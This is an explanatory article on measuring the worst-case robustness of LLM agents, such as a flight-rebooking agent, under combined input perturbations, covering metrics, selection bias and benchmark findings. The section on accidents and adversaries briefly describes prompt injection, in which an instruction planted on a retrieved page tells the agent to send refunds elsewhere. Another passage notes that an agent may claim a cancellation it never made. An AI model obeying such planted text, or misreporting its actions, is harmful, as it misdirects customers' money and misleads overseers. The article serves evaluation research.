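# Worst-Case Robustness Testing of LLM Agents Under Combined Input Perturbations

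## Agents, perturbations and the worst case

Worst-case robustness testing measures how well an AI agent performs under the most damaging input changes the tester allows. These agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. The model can only produce text, so an agent adds software that carries out the actions the model writes down, such as searching for flights or updating a database, and returns the results to the model, which then chooses its next step. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop."

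An agent that completes a task under clean test conditions can fail it after a trivial change, such as a synonym, a renamed field or a slow server. Some failures appear only when several such changes occur together.

### What an agent reads

An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task, from the request to the final state. During an episode, the model reads the user's request, system instructions that set out the operating company's rules and procedures, descriptions of the available tools with their names and arguments, the tools' replies, documents retrieved by search, and the conversation so far, including the agent's own earlier steps. Each action also affects what the model reads next. If an ambiguous tool reply leads the agent to open the wrong reservation, the details it reads next will be about that reservation.

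Customer service is a common test bed for agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 300 flights between 20 US cities, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools, six of which change the database. The agent must follow a written policy on baggage, refunds and flight changes, and a second language model plays the customer.

A passenger writes to a simple agent of this kind, "Move my Thursday flight to Denver to the first direct flight on Friday." The agent looks up the reservation, searches Friday's flights, reads the fare rules, calls the tool that changes the booking and tells the passenger what the change cost.

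### Perturbations

A perturbation is a defined change to something the agent reads that leaves the correct outcome of the task unchanged. Four of them could affect the rebooking agent:

- **Reworded request.** The passenger writes, "Thursday no longer works, put me on Friday's earliest nonstop to Denver instead."
- **Renamed tool.** The tool that changes bookings appears as "submit_itinerary" where it used to be "update_reservation". It does the same thing, and calls under the new name work.
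- **Delayed tool reply.** The confirmation of the booking change takes 30 seconds, and until then the agent sees only a notice that the change is processing.
- **Irrelevant document.** The search step returns a page about travelling with pets alongside the fare rules.

Severity is the strength of a perturbation. For example, the delay could be 5, 30 or 120 seconds, and the agent could receive one page about pets or twenty. A perturbation combination is a choice of perturbations, each at a stated severity, that the tester applies in the same episode. The perturbation set contains every combination the tester allows. If each of the four changes is either on or off, the set has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 members: the clean run with nothing changed, four single changes, six pairs, four triples and one run with all four.

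Testers do not agree on what a severity level measures. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), a small study of simulated tasks that include flight booking, combines reworded tasks with faulty tools. Its light level of rewording swaps synonyms, changes date formats and reorders constraints. The medium level adds irrelevant details, mid-task corrections and full paraphrases, so a higher level means more kinds of edit as well as stronger ones. For tool faults, the levels set how often calls fail, with roughly 15 to 20 percent failing at the medium level. A result "at medium severity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale it refers to.

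There is also no standard way to classify perturbations. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide them into rephrased instructions, changes to the environment that keep its meaning (such as a reordered field or a new date format) and faults such as timeouts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the environmental kind with an agent that reads graduates' first names and surnames from separate columns of a table and announces them in that order. A robust agent still says the names in the right order after someone reformats the table. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, define twelve families of perturbation by combining four places where a change can occur (the user's message, the written procedures, carried-over context and the tool descriptions) with three problems with the information there (missing, redundant or incorrect).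 They apply only one family to any given episode.

### When a change tests nothing

A perturbation is valid only if the task keeps the same right answer and the agent can still reach it. Replacing "Friday" with "the weekend" in the passenger's request changes the right answer. Removing the only tool that can change a booking makes the task impossible. Failure in either case is not evidence about the agent's robustness. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that every task remain solvable under the added noise.

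Xu and colleagues apply this requirement using two language models. One writes the change, and the other checks that it affects only one input, preserves the goal, leaves at least one successful path and allows the episode to run. A change that fails any of these checks goes back for rewriting. Missing information needs extra care because the agent may be unable to finish until someone supplies it. In a corporate-finance task, they removed a valuation figure needed for the calculation, kept the correct answer unchanged and had a simulated user provide the figure if the agent asked. The test then measures whether the agent asks for the figure or invents one.

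Ensuring that a perturbation is valid is harder than defining validity. The noise types that Wang and colleagues list include changes to the user's main goal and tools that return false facts. If the passenger decides to fly on Saturday instead of Friday, the correct booking changes too. If the flight search gives a wrong departure time and no other source contradicts it, no agent could know that it is wrong. Such cases are fair only if the screening for solvability removes the invalid ones. Gupta's catalogue of faults includes a similar case, a hard limit on tool calls, like that after an account suspension, which retrying cannot clear. Unless the agent can make the booking another way, this fault tests whether it reports failure honestly, which is useful to know but is a different test.

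These defects distort a worst-case test more than an ordinary one, because a single invalid change can determine the minimum score, while a handful among hundreds barely affects the average.

### Deciding whether the agent succeeded

The success check is the rule, program or judge model that decides whether an episode succeeded. For agents that act on a database, it usually checks the database's final state. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent can say it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did. In τ-bench, the final database must match the one correct outcome exactly, and the agent's messages must contain every fact the customer needed. This suits perturbation testing because the agent can take different steps when the input changes and still pass.

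The check is an incomplete measure of success. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could breach policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses the airline check and has the same gap. A judge model records whether the agent followed policy, but its verdict does not affect the score.

Checks can also fail agents that acted correctly. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Perturbations can expose more faults like these. The τ-bench check searches for required facts as exact strings, such as "54.04" for an amount of money. If a tester translates the customer's request into French and the agent correctly answers "54,04", the check records a failure. A search for the worst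 combination will tend to find such cases, so anyone who reports a breaking combination has to read the episode as well as the score.

### Accidents and adversaries

Most of the changes described so far happen by accident, as when customers phrase things differently, engineers rename tools, or servers slow down. An adversary chooses changes on purpose. For example, someone who can edit a page that the agent will retrieve might plant an instruction there to send refunds to another account, an attack called prompt injection. The planted text can still meet the definition of a perturbation, because it doesn't change the passenger's correct rebooking. But accidents have a frequency, even if it is hard to measure, so one can ask how often they do harm, whereas an attacker who finds a text that works will use it every time.

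Studies differ in how they separate attacks from accidental changes. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their study. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, call every damaging rewording an "adversarial prompt", including typos that ordinary users make, and concede that this stretches the term. Part of the confusion arises because a tester can search deliberately among purely accidental changes. Wang and colleagues took their noise types from logs of real interactions between users and agents, then tuned the noise generator to hurt a strong reference agent as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The search represents bad luck, since the set-up includes no attacker.

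The worst-case view comes from image classification. In the 2010s, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image, and they called the changed images adversarial examples. One response was min-max training, which finds the small change to each training image that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the changed image. Zhu and colleagues applied the search step to language models, looking within a set of permitted edits for the one that most harmed a model's answers. Permitted edits are harder to define for text than for images, where a limit on how much each pixel may change is enough. Zhu and colleagues had to ask people whether the altered prompts were still acceptable, and at least 85 percent of them agreed that they were.

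### How fast the combinations multiply

Sixteen combinations are few enough to run in full. A more realistic set might have ten perturbations with four settings each (off and three severities), which gives 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations for every task.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one pass through 50 τ-bench airline tasks cost $10.73 with DeepSeek V3 and $180.49 with Claude Opus 4.1, or about 21 cents and $3.61 per episode. At those rates, running every combination once on a single task would cost about $225,000 with DeepSeek V3 and $3.8 million with Claude Opus 4.1.

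Testing each combination once is also not enough. The same agent can succeed and fail on identical inputs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with that randomness set to zero wherever the model allowed it, and still found that agents often failed to repeat a success. Each combination therefore has a probability of success, which the tester can only estimate by repeating the test. Ten repeats of each combination would mean more than ten million episodes per task.

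### What an average hides

Three figures summarise an agent's results. The clean success rate is the share of episodes that succeed with no perturbation. The average perturbed success rate is the success rate averaged over the perturbations in the test. The worst-case success rate is the agent's success probability under the most damaging allowed combination of perturbations for each task, averaged over the tasks. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives simple formulas for the average and the worst case. A breaking combination is one that lowers the success probability on a task below a threshold the tester stated in advance.

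Suppose the rebooking agent's success rate is 98 percent, but falls to 5 percent when the renamed tool and the delayed reply occur together. Under the old name, the agent checks the reservation after a delay before trying again. The new name, "submit_itinerary", suggests a form waiting in a queue, so when the "processing" notice appears, the agent submits a second time and the passenger pays the change fee twice.

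A tester who applies each change separately measures a 98 percent success rate every time and misses the failure caused by combining the renamed tool with the delay. A tester who runs all 16 combinations equally often gets an average of about 75 percent, because four of them include that pair. The average could be much higher in real use. If one episode in 100 has the renamed tool, one in 50 has the delay, and the two are independent, they coincide once in 5,000 episodes and the overall success rate is still 97.98 percent. The worst-case success rate for this task is 5 percent however often the pair occurs.

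The failure in this example is rare but reproducible, so trying again is very unlikely to help a passenger who encounters it. The assumption that the perturbations are independent is also doubtful, since software updates rename tools and servers tend to be slow on the days of those updates. An average over ordinary days would then understate the damage on days when these problems coincide.

The worst case matters more when no one reviews the agent's actions before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If an airline employee approves each rebooking, the average success rate is a fair guide to how much work the agent saves. If the agent charges cards on its own, the worst case deserves more weight, especially where the harm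 is hard to reverse. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average would make an agent look good even if it behaved safely 99 percent of the time and caused a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent. Volume also matters, because a one-in-5,000 coincidence occurs about 200 times a year at a million rebookings annually. The average over ordinary traffic offers little reassurance against an attacker who can choose the inputs.

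A worst-case score depends on which perturbations the tester allows. *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses the lowest completion rate among three fault conditions as its worst case. Adding harsher perturbations can push almost any agent's score towards zero, while allowing only mild ones can give a fragile agent a high score. Two worst-case rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same combinations of perturbations and, where they could not run them all, searched equally hard for the most damaging ones.

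## How worst-case success rate is defined and calculated

Suppose a tester runs an agent on N tasks, each under M perturbation combinations. Let s<sub>i,m</sub> be 1 if the agent succeeds on task i under combination m, and 0 if it fails. *AI Agent Systems*, a survey from January 2026, gives two scores for these results:

RobustSucc = (1/NM) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>m</sub> s<sub>i,m</sub>

WorstSucc = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>m</sub> s<sub>i,m</sub>

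RobustSucc, the average perturbed success rate, is the share of all N × M episodes that succeed. WorstSucc is the average of each task's lowest result, so a task counts only if the agent passes it under every combination.

A single 0 or 1 cannot describe an agent that sometimes fails on identical inputs. Let p<sub>i</sub>(d) be the probability that the agent succeeds on task i under combination d, and let D be the perturbation set. The worst-case success rate is then

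W = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>d in D</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(d)

For the rebooking agent, the minimum is the 0.05 that applies whenever the renamed tool and the delay occur together.

Testers who have set a threshold for breaking combinations can adapt W to report the share of tasks on which the minimum stays at or above it. Those who grade perturbations by severity, as Gupta does, can report a separate W for each level. If each level also includes all the milder combinations, W cannot rise as severity increases.

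### One worst combination or one for each task

W uses the most damaging combination for each task. A tester could instead look for the one combination that does the most damage across all tasks. The answers can differ even with three tasks and two combinations, A and B:

| Task | Success under A | Success under B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
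| Mean | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The agent succeeds in four of the six episodes, so its average success rate is 2/3. It passes two of the three tasks under A and two of the three under B, so its success rate under the single worst combination is also 2/3. The per-task worst case is 1/3, because the agent passes only task 3 under both combinations. The per-task worst case is never higher than the success rate under the single worst combination, which is never higher than the average.

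The right choice depends on how the perturbations reach users. When an airline's engineers rename a tool, the change affects every passenger, so the single worst combination is the natural measure for tool names. Passengers choose their own words, and phrasing that makes the agent fail a refund request may be harmless in a request to change seats, so a per-task minimum suits wording better. If the perturbation set contains both kinds of change, the tester can use a mixed measure. For each tool name, the tester takes the agent's score on each task under the worst wording and averages these scores over the tasks. The lowest average across tool names is the worst-case success rate.

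Published scores differ on this point. OccuBench's worst case is the lowest of three completion rates, one for each fault condition, so it is a single-combination measure. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under perturbation by clean accuracy and cap the result at 1. If A in the table were the clean condition and B the perturbed one, this ratio would be 1, a perfect score, even though the agent fails task 1 only under perturbation. The ratio measures the change in overall accuracy, so gains on some tasks can offset failures on others.

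Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, chose the worst case separately for each request. They wrote ten paraphrases of each user request, reviewed them by hand, and scored a model's answers by how often a judge model preferred them to GPT-4 Turbo's. Llama-2-70B-chat won 29 percent of comparisons averaged over all eleven wordings (the original and ten paraphrases), but only 9 percent with the worst wording for each request. The three Llama models in the study had the same worst wording on only 2 percent of requests. The study tested older chat models answering single questions, so its figures don't carry over to agents, but the small overlap is a reason to search for the worst combination separately for each system.

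### Why one run per combination misleads

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time under every combination of perturbations has a true worst-case success rate of 0.9. If the tester runs each of sixteen combinations once, the task counts as a success under WorstSucc only if all sixteen independent runs succeed, which happens with probability 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 0.19. Over many such tasks, the tester would report a worst-case success rate of about 19 percent and wrongly attribute the drop to the perturbations.

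The score also falls as the test includes more combinations. With 64 equally harmless combinations, the chance of passing every run drops to about 0.1 percent. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time still passes all 16 runs only 85 percent of the time.

Some variation remains even when the model's random choice of words is turned off. Rabanser and colleagues attribute it to the hardware and software that run the model. Rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, and that order can change with the number of other requests the server is handling. A small difference early in an episode can lead the agent to make a different tool call and so receive different replies.

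Estimating p<sub>i</sub>(d) therefore takes several runs under each combination.

### The lowest of many noisy scores

Even ten runs per combination give too low an estimate of the worst-case success rate. For the agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time under all sixteen combinations, the lowest of the sixteen scores will average about 0.71. With 100 runs per combination, the average rises to about 0.84, still below the true rate of 0.90. That requires 1,600 episodes per task, or nearly $5,800 at the $3.61 an episode that Claude Opus 4.1 cost on the τ-bench airline tasks.

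The shortfall comes from selection bias. Each score is equally likely to be too low by chance, but the tester keeps only the lowest, which usually is too low. Statisticians more often study the opposite case, the winner's curse, in which the highest of several scores is chosen and the winner turns out to be worse than its score suggested. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives this effect from Jensen's inequality, a result about averages of curved functions. For a minimum the direction reverses, so the expected value of the lowest estimate is at most the lowest true value. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves when the bias disappears for a maximum. In the version for a minimum, the truly worst combination (or every one of them, if several tie) must have the lowest score in every possible sample.

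There is a limit to how large the bias can be. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove that for M independent scores it is at most

√((M − 1)/2M) × √V

where V is the sum of the scores' variances. They state the result for a maximum, but it applies equally to a minimum. In the ten-run example each score has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1/10 = 0.009, so V is 0.144 and the limit is about 0.26. The actual bias is 0.19.

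Repeating each combination more times reduces the bias, but adding tasks does not. Each task's measured minimum is too low on average, so the mean over 500 tasks is too low by as much as the mean over five. Adding tasks still shrinks the error bar, which makes the wrong figure look more precise. Extra repeats matter most on tasks where the agent's results vary. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. A short round of repeats under a few combinations could sort tasks the same way and show where extra runs would be most useful.

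A tester looking for one worst combination across all tasks can also reduce the bias by running every combination on the same tasks. Viakhirev and colleagues measured the benefit when choosing the best, rather than the worst, of eight ways to prompt a small language model with a budget of 64 exam questions. When all eight were scored on the same 64 questions, the winner's score was 3 percentage points higher than the best option's true score. When each option got eight separate questions, it was 19 points higher. With shared questions, each option is scored on all 64 instead of eight, and an unusually hard question lowers every option's score instead of just one.

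### Testing the chosen combination again

A common way to correct selection bias is to choose the worst combination using one batch of runs, then run that combination again and report only the new results. The new runs played no part in the choice, so their results aren't biased by the bad luck that helped single out the combination. If the agent fails again at a similar rate, the combination really is harmful.

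Re-testing has a bias of its own, in the other direction. The new runs give a fair estimate for the chosen combination, but the tester may have chosen the wrong one. Two agents illustrate both errors. The first succeeds 90 percent of the time under all sixteen combinations. The second does so under fifteen of them, but only 60 percent of the time under the last. The tester gives each combination ten runs, picks the lowest score (at random if several tie) and re-tests that combination. On average, the results are:

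| Agent | True worst case | Lowest of the 16 scores | Fresh re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 under all sixteen | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 under fifteen, 0.6 under one | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

For the first agent, the re-test removes the bias completely because it doesn't matter which combination the tester picks. For the second agent, the first batch identifies the harmful combination only about 72 percent of the time. In the other cases, the tester re-tests a combination with a true rate of 0.9, which raises the average to 0.68. The uncorrected minimum is therefore closer to the second agent's true worst-case rate.

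van Hasselt proves that this can happen in general. Choosing on one set of data and scoring on another never overestimates a maximum on average, so it never underestimates a minimum, and its bias can be larger than the one it replaces. He also notes that for most families of distributions no estimator is free of bias in every case. Testers therefore have to decide which way they would rather be wrong. Someone who claims that a particular combination breaks the agent should re-test it, because the claim might rest on a few unlucky runs. Someone who claims that the agent withstands every combination in a small set can report the uncorrected minimum, which tends to count against the claim.

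Re-testing several of the lowest-scoring combinations lowers the chance of missing the worst one. Reporting the lowest of the new scores would bring back some of the selection bias, so the tester needs another round of fresh runs for the final figure.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a more elaborate version for prompt searches. After the search ends, they fix a shortlist of candidate prompts. They then split a separate pool of test questions many times, each time using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and average the scores. This average describes how well the weighting rule performs on new questions, which may differ from the score of the prompt that happened to win.

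Their method would need changes before it could estimate a worst case. Its confidence intervals require weights that change smoothly with the scores, but a minimum puts all the weight on the lowest-scoring combination. Reversing the signs would give lower scores more weight, but with the setting used in their main experiments, a combination with 5 percent success would get only about 2.3 times the weight of one with 90 percent success. The result would be closer to an average than to a worst case.

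### When the search misses combinations

So far the tester has run every combination in the set. With a million combinations that is impossible, and the minimum over those tested can only be equal to or higher than the minimum over all of them. An incomplete search therefore overstates worst-case success, while noise in the scores understates it. For any one task, the total error is the sum of two parts:

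reported minimum − true minimum = (lowest p among tested combinations − lowest p in the whole set) + (reported minimum − lowest p among tested combinations)

The first bracket is the error from incomplete search, which is never negative. The second is the error from noise, which is zero or negative on average when the scores are unbiased.

The two errors can differ greatly in size, as the rebooking agent shows. Suppose a tester runs only the clean condition and the four single changes, ten times each. The agent's true success rate is 0.98 under all five, and the lowest of the five scores averages about 0.93. That average is 0.05 below the true worst case for the tested conditions. It is 0.88 above the true worst case for the whole set, because no run included both the renamed tool and the delay. More runs of the same five conditions would correct only the smaller error. In another test the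 two errors might cancel, but a reader couldn't tell that from the reported score alone.

After a fresh re-test, the two remaining sources of bias both raise the score. The search may have missed the worst combination, and the tester may have picked a less harmful one from those it found. The re-tested score is therefore an upper limit on worst-case success for that task, apart from chance variation in the new runs, which a confidence bound can account for. A score of 5 percent is good evidence that the worst case is about 5 percent or lower, but a score of 98 percent is very little evidence about combinations that nobody ran.

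### Allowing a small share of bad combinations

A single combination of perturbations out of a million can determine the worst-case success rate. Some definitions of robustness tolerate such exceptions. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a strict standard and a looser one.

Uniform and probabilistic robustness both start from the agent's average score over perturbations up to a certain size, drawn from a stated distribution. Uniform robustness requires that no perturbation within that size lowers the score more than ε below the average. Probabilistic robustness allows larger drops, as long as a perturbation drawn from the distribution causes one with probability at most β. Wang, Li and colleagues consider the uniform standard too restrictive in practice and train their agents to meet the probabilistic one.

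The rebooking agent's average success rate is about 0.75 when all sixteen combinations are equally likely. With a margin of 0.1, it fails the uniform standard because four combinations lower its success rate to 0.05. It meets the probabilistic standard only if β is at least 0.25. If the tester instead uses the earlier traffic estimate, in which the rename and the delay coincide once in 5,000 episodes, it meets the probabilistic standard with β = 0.0002. A report that an agent is probabilistically robust is therefore incomplete without the assumed distribution of combinations.

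Both standards measure drops from the average perturbed score, so an agent can meet them by performing badly under every perturbation. An agent that succeeds 98 percent of the time on clean inputs and 10 percent of the time under every perturbation would count as uniformly robust if the distribution contained only perturbed episodes. Anyone using these definitions should therefore report the average as well. The score under each perturbation is also an expectation over tasks, so the uniform standard uses the same worst combination for all tasks, and an agent can meet it even if its success rate on a single task collapses.

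Wang, Li and colleagues perturb the agent's policy (the model that chooses its actions), not its inputs. They add noise to the model's internal signals, remove some of its parts, or store its numbers at lower precision. In one test, removing 20 percent of the channels in certain layers reduced an agent's performance to nearly zero on WebShop, a simulated online store. The definitions also apply to changes in what an agent reads, but the experiments don't measure how well an agent copes with those changes.

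### Success in every repeated run

People often confuse worst-case success with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, their unbiased estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. An agent with nine successes in ten runs has an estimated pass^2 of 36/45, or 0.8.

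If an agent succeeds with the same probability R in every independent run of a task, its pass^k on that task is R<sup>k</sup>. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k can be higher when the runs share a hidden condition. For example, a server might be fast on 90 percent of days, with the agent always succeeding on those days and always failing on the rest. Eight runs on the same random day would then all succeed 90 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for eight independent runs with the same average success rate.

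Pass^k and worst-case success rate can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent succeeds 90 percent of the time under every combination of perturbations, so its pass^8 is 0.43 and its worst-case success rate is 0.9. A second agent always succeeds on clean inputs but always fails when a particular tool is renamed, so its pass^8 on clean inputs is 1 and its worst-case success rate is 0.

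Recent models differ widely on pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58 percent of runs and had an estimated pass^20 of 47 percent. GPT-5.2, an older model, succeeded in 46 percent of runs, but its estimated pass^20 was 12 percent, and it passed 44 of the tasks, about 9 percent, on all 20 attempts. An agent with a 58 percent chance on every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so Astra's successes were concentrated on tasks it could do reliably. These results don't measure how either model would cope with a renamed tool.

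WorstSucc and pass^k are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike. *Claw-Eval* (2026) writes pass^k using the minimum over repeated runs, and WorstSucc takes the same minimum over perturbations. If the perturbations have no effect and each combination is run once, WorstSucc over sixteen combinations estimates pass^16. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench-style tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate and calls the result a "robustness measure". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) separates consistency, the agreement between repeated runs of the same task, from robustness, the effect of changes such as paraphrases and tool failures.

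Repeated runs may still include some accidental perturbation. The simulated customer in τ-bench words its messages differently each time, so Yao and colleagues say that pass^k also measures how well an agent handles variations in the conversation. But because those variations arise by chance, twenty runs may never include the wording most likely to make the agent fail.

A tester who needs the agent to succeed every time under difficult conditions can combine the two measures by estimating pass^k for each combination and taking the lowest result for each task. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.9 under its worst combination would score 0.43 for eight runs. The lowest estimate has the same selection bias as before, so the tester still needs new runs of the chosen combination.

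## Controlled experiments with single and combined perturbations

A controlled experiment runs an agent on the same tasks with and without a change, while keeping the model, tools and success check fixed. If the success rates differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference. Most experiments on agents make one change per episode. A few combine two, but they have covered only a handful of the possible pairs.

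### One change at a time

Xu and colleagues ran ten recent models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law) and Toolathlon (long jobs across everyday software). Each task had a clean version and twelve perturbed versions, one for each perturbation family, so each model ran 300 perturbed episodes per benchmark. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, relative losses of 21.8 and 26.4 percent.

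Robustness varied widely between models. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7 percent of its score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score of the ten models but lost the most, falling from 88 to 47. Robustness on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of robustness on the other. Kimi-K3 lost only 2.5 percent on APEX-Agents but 28.1 percent on Toolathlon. Among the five models with full results, changes to the written procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while removing information from the user's request did by far the most on Toolathlon.

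The size of an edit does not reliably predict the harm it does. For Hunyuan-3-High, a model from Tencent, giving a tool a false description lowered success by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. Each figure comes from about 20 episodes, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Xu and colleagues plausibly suggest that a missing tool is easy to detect and work around, whereas a tool with a false description still runs and raises no error. They also read 30 episodes in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after passing the clean one. In 27 of them, the model never flagged a possible problem.

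Wang and colleagues tested 24 models and separated noise in the user's messages from noise in the tools' replies. Accuracy fell by 20.8 percent on average, and tool noise lowered it more than user noise did. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 81 percent of tasks in clean conditions, 72 percent with noisy users and 61 percent with noisy tools. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can often guess what an unclear request meant, but can't reconstruct facts that a failed tool never returned. Some of the gap may also come from unfair tests, since the tool noise includes false facts that an agent may have no way to check.

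For most of the models in this part of the study, noise also did more harm in the middle of an episode than near the start or the end. A delay during the first flight search and the same delay during the final booking are therefore different perturbations, and a tester who treats them as one tests fewer perturbations than the agent will encounter in use.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) gives up some realism for tighter control. In each task, the model picks a tool, fills in the arguments for a single call and interprets the reply. Seven models attempted 48 tasks under 14 subtypes of perturbation at three severities, for a total of about 14,000 perturbed runs. The average success rate fell from 0.979 in clean conditions to 0.869 at light severity, 0.724 at medium and 0.491 at heavy.

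That steady decline does not hold for every subtype. Before any model runs, a program scores how much each edit degrades the information, and the severity levels come from that score. Higher levels are therefore not necessarily harder for models. Some severe tool-execution faults turned out easier than milder ones, because an explicit failure message is easier to interpret than a mixture of old and new data. A tester who runs only the most severe setting of each perturbation can miss the one that does the most harm.

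The hardest subtype, which removes information from a tool's reply, had an average success of 0.142, but many of those tasks may have had no recoverable answer. A human annotator who saw only the altered replies could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 of the light cases sampled, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that systematically unrecoverable tasks do not explain the failures. That is fair for the light cases, but 13 of the 20 heavy ones look invalid unless the model could find the missing information elsewhere.

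### Perturbations taken from real failures

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ties each of its 22 perturbation types to a published study or a fault report on GitHub, because a worst-case score is of little practical use if the worst case never happens. In one report, a user's typo ended up in a tool's name and crashed the program. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name, which froze OpenAI's software for building agents. In a third, LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents, set no time limit on requests by default, so a slow tool could leave an agent waiting forever.

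Turning such a report into a test changes the fault. The endless wait became a message that the tool had timed out, which reaches the model at once and is far easier to handle than silence. The frozen program became decoy tools that share the right tool's name. This tests whether the model can tell the tools apart, but in the original fault the software stopped before the model could choose. A fault report also establishes only that something happened at least once, not how often, whereas the tests of runtime errors inject one into the first tool call of every episode.

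Most of the 21 models were small, with up to 32 billion parameters, but the set also included OpenAI's older o4-mini. Each of the 199 tasks involves a single request. Typos and paraphrases lowered every model's score by less than 5 points. With 199 tasks, the margin of error on a model's clean score is about 6 points, so many of these losses are indistinguishable from zero. Decoy tools mostly lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, runtime errors by about 30, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust to runtime errors or misleading tool information.

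The figure for runtime errors depends on a debatable scoring rule. A model earns full marks if it responds to the error with the correct tool call and none if it gives up. That makes sense after a timeout, but one of the six errors is a refusal of access, and Zheng and colleagues say a permission denial usually should not trigger a retry. An agent that stops and reports the refusal would therefore fail under this rule but pass under their scheme.

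The two studies also seem to disagree about the effect of changing tool names and descriptions. Zheng and colleagues measured average success of 0.930 after renaming tools and 0.927 after making their descriptions vaguer. Zhou and colleagues measured the 40-point loss with weaker models and a harsher test, in which a decoy, sometimes with a name ending such as "_Fast" or "_Budget", appeared beside the right tool. Neither experiment shows how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the decoys.

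Some of these "single" perturbations already combine several changes. Among the changes to tool information, Zhou and colleagues found the largest drops when they abbreviated the correct tool's name as well as changing a description and a decoy. The heavy level in *ToolRobustBench* often adds further edits to those in the medium level. When success drops under combined changes, the cause may be one change, all of them acting separately, or their interaction. Distinguishing these causes requires testing the changes both alone and together.

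### Measuring an interaction

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 percent of clean episodes, 90 percent when a tool has a new name (change A), 88 percent when a reply arrives late (change B) and 55 percent with both. These numbers are invented. On their own, the two changes cost 5 and 7 points. If the losses simply added up, the agent would succeed 83 percent of the time with both. Its actual rate is 28 points lower, and this difference is the interaction:

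interaction = p(AB) − p(A) − p(B) + p(clean)

0.55 − 0.90 − 0.88 + 0.95 = −0.28

A negative interaction means that the changes together lower the success rate by more than the sum of their separate losses. A positive one means that they lower it by less, often because both cause the same episodes to fail. The rebooking agent succeeds 98 percent of the time with neither change or with only the renamed tool or the delay, but 5 percent of the time with both. The interaction is therefore 0.05 − 0.98 − 0.98 + 0.98 = −0.93, and the entire loss comes from the combination.

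The formula requires all four success rates, which can be measured with a crossed design, also called a factorial design. Running only the clean and combined conditions would show success falling from 95 to 55 percent, but the renamed tool alone might have caused the entire drop.

The interaction estimate combines four measured rates, so it also combines their errors. With 100 independent episodes in each condition, the invented example has a standard error of about 7 points, which puts an interaction of −28 points about four standard errors from zero. With 16 episodes in each, the standard error is 17.5 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about −62 to +6, which includes zero. An experiment can therefore be large enough to detect the effect of each change but too small to detect an interaction of the same size.

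The same average interaction can come from different patterns across tasks. The average interaction of −0.28 might be −0.28 on every task, or it might be −0.93 on 30 percent of tasks and zero on the rest. The second pattern matters far more for the worst case, and distinguishing the two requires repeated runs of individual tasks.

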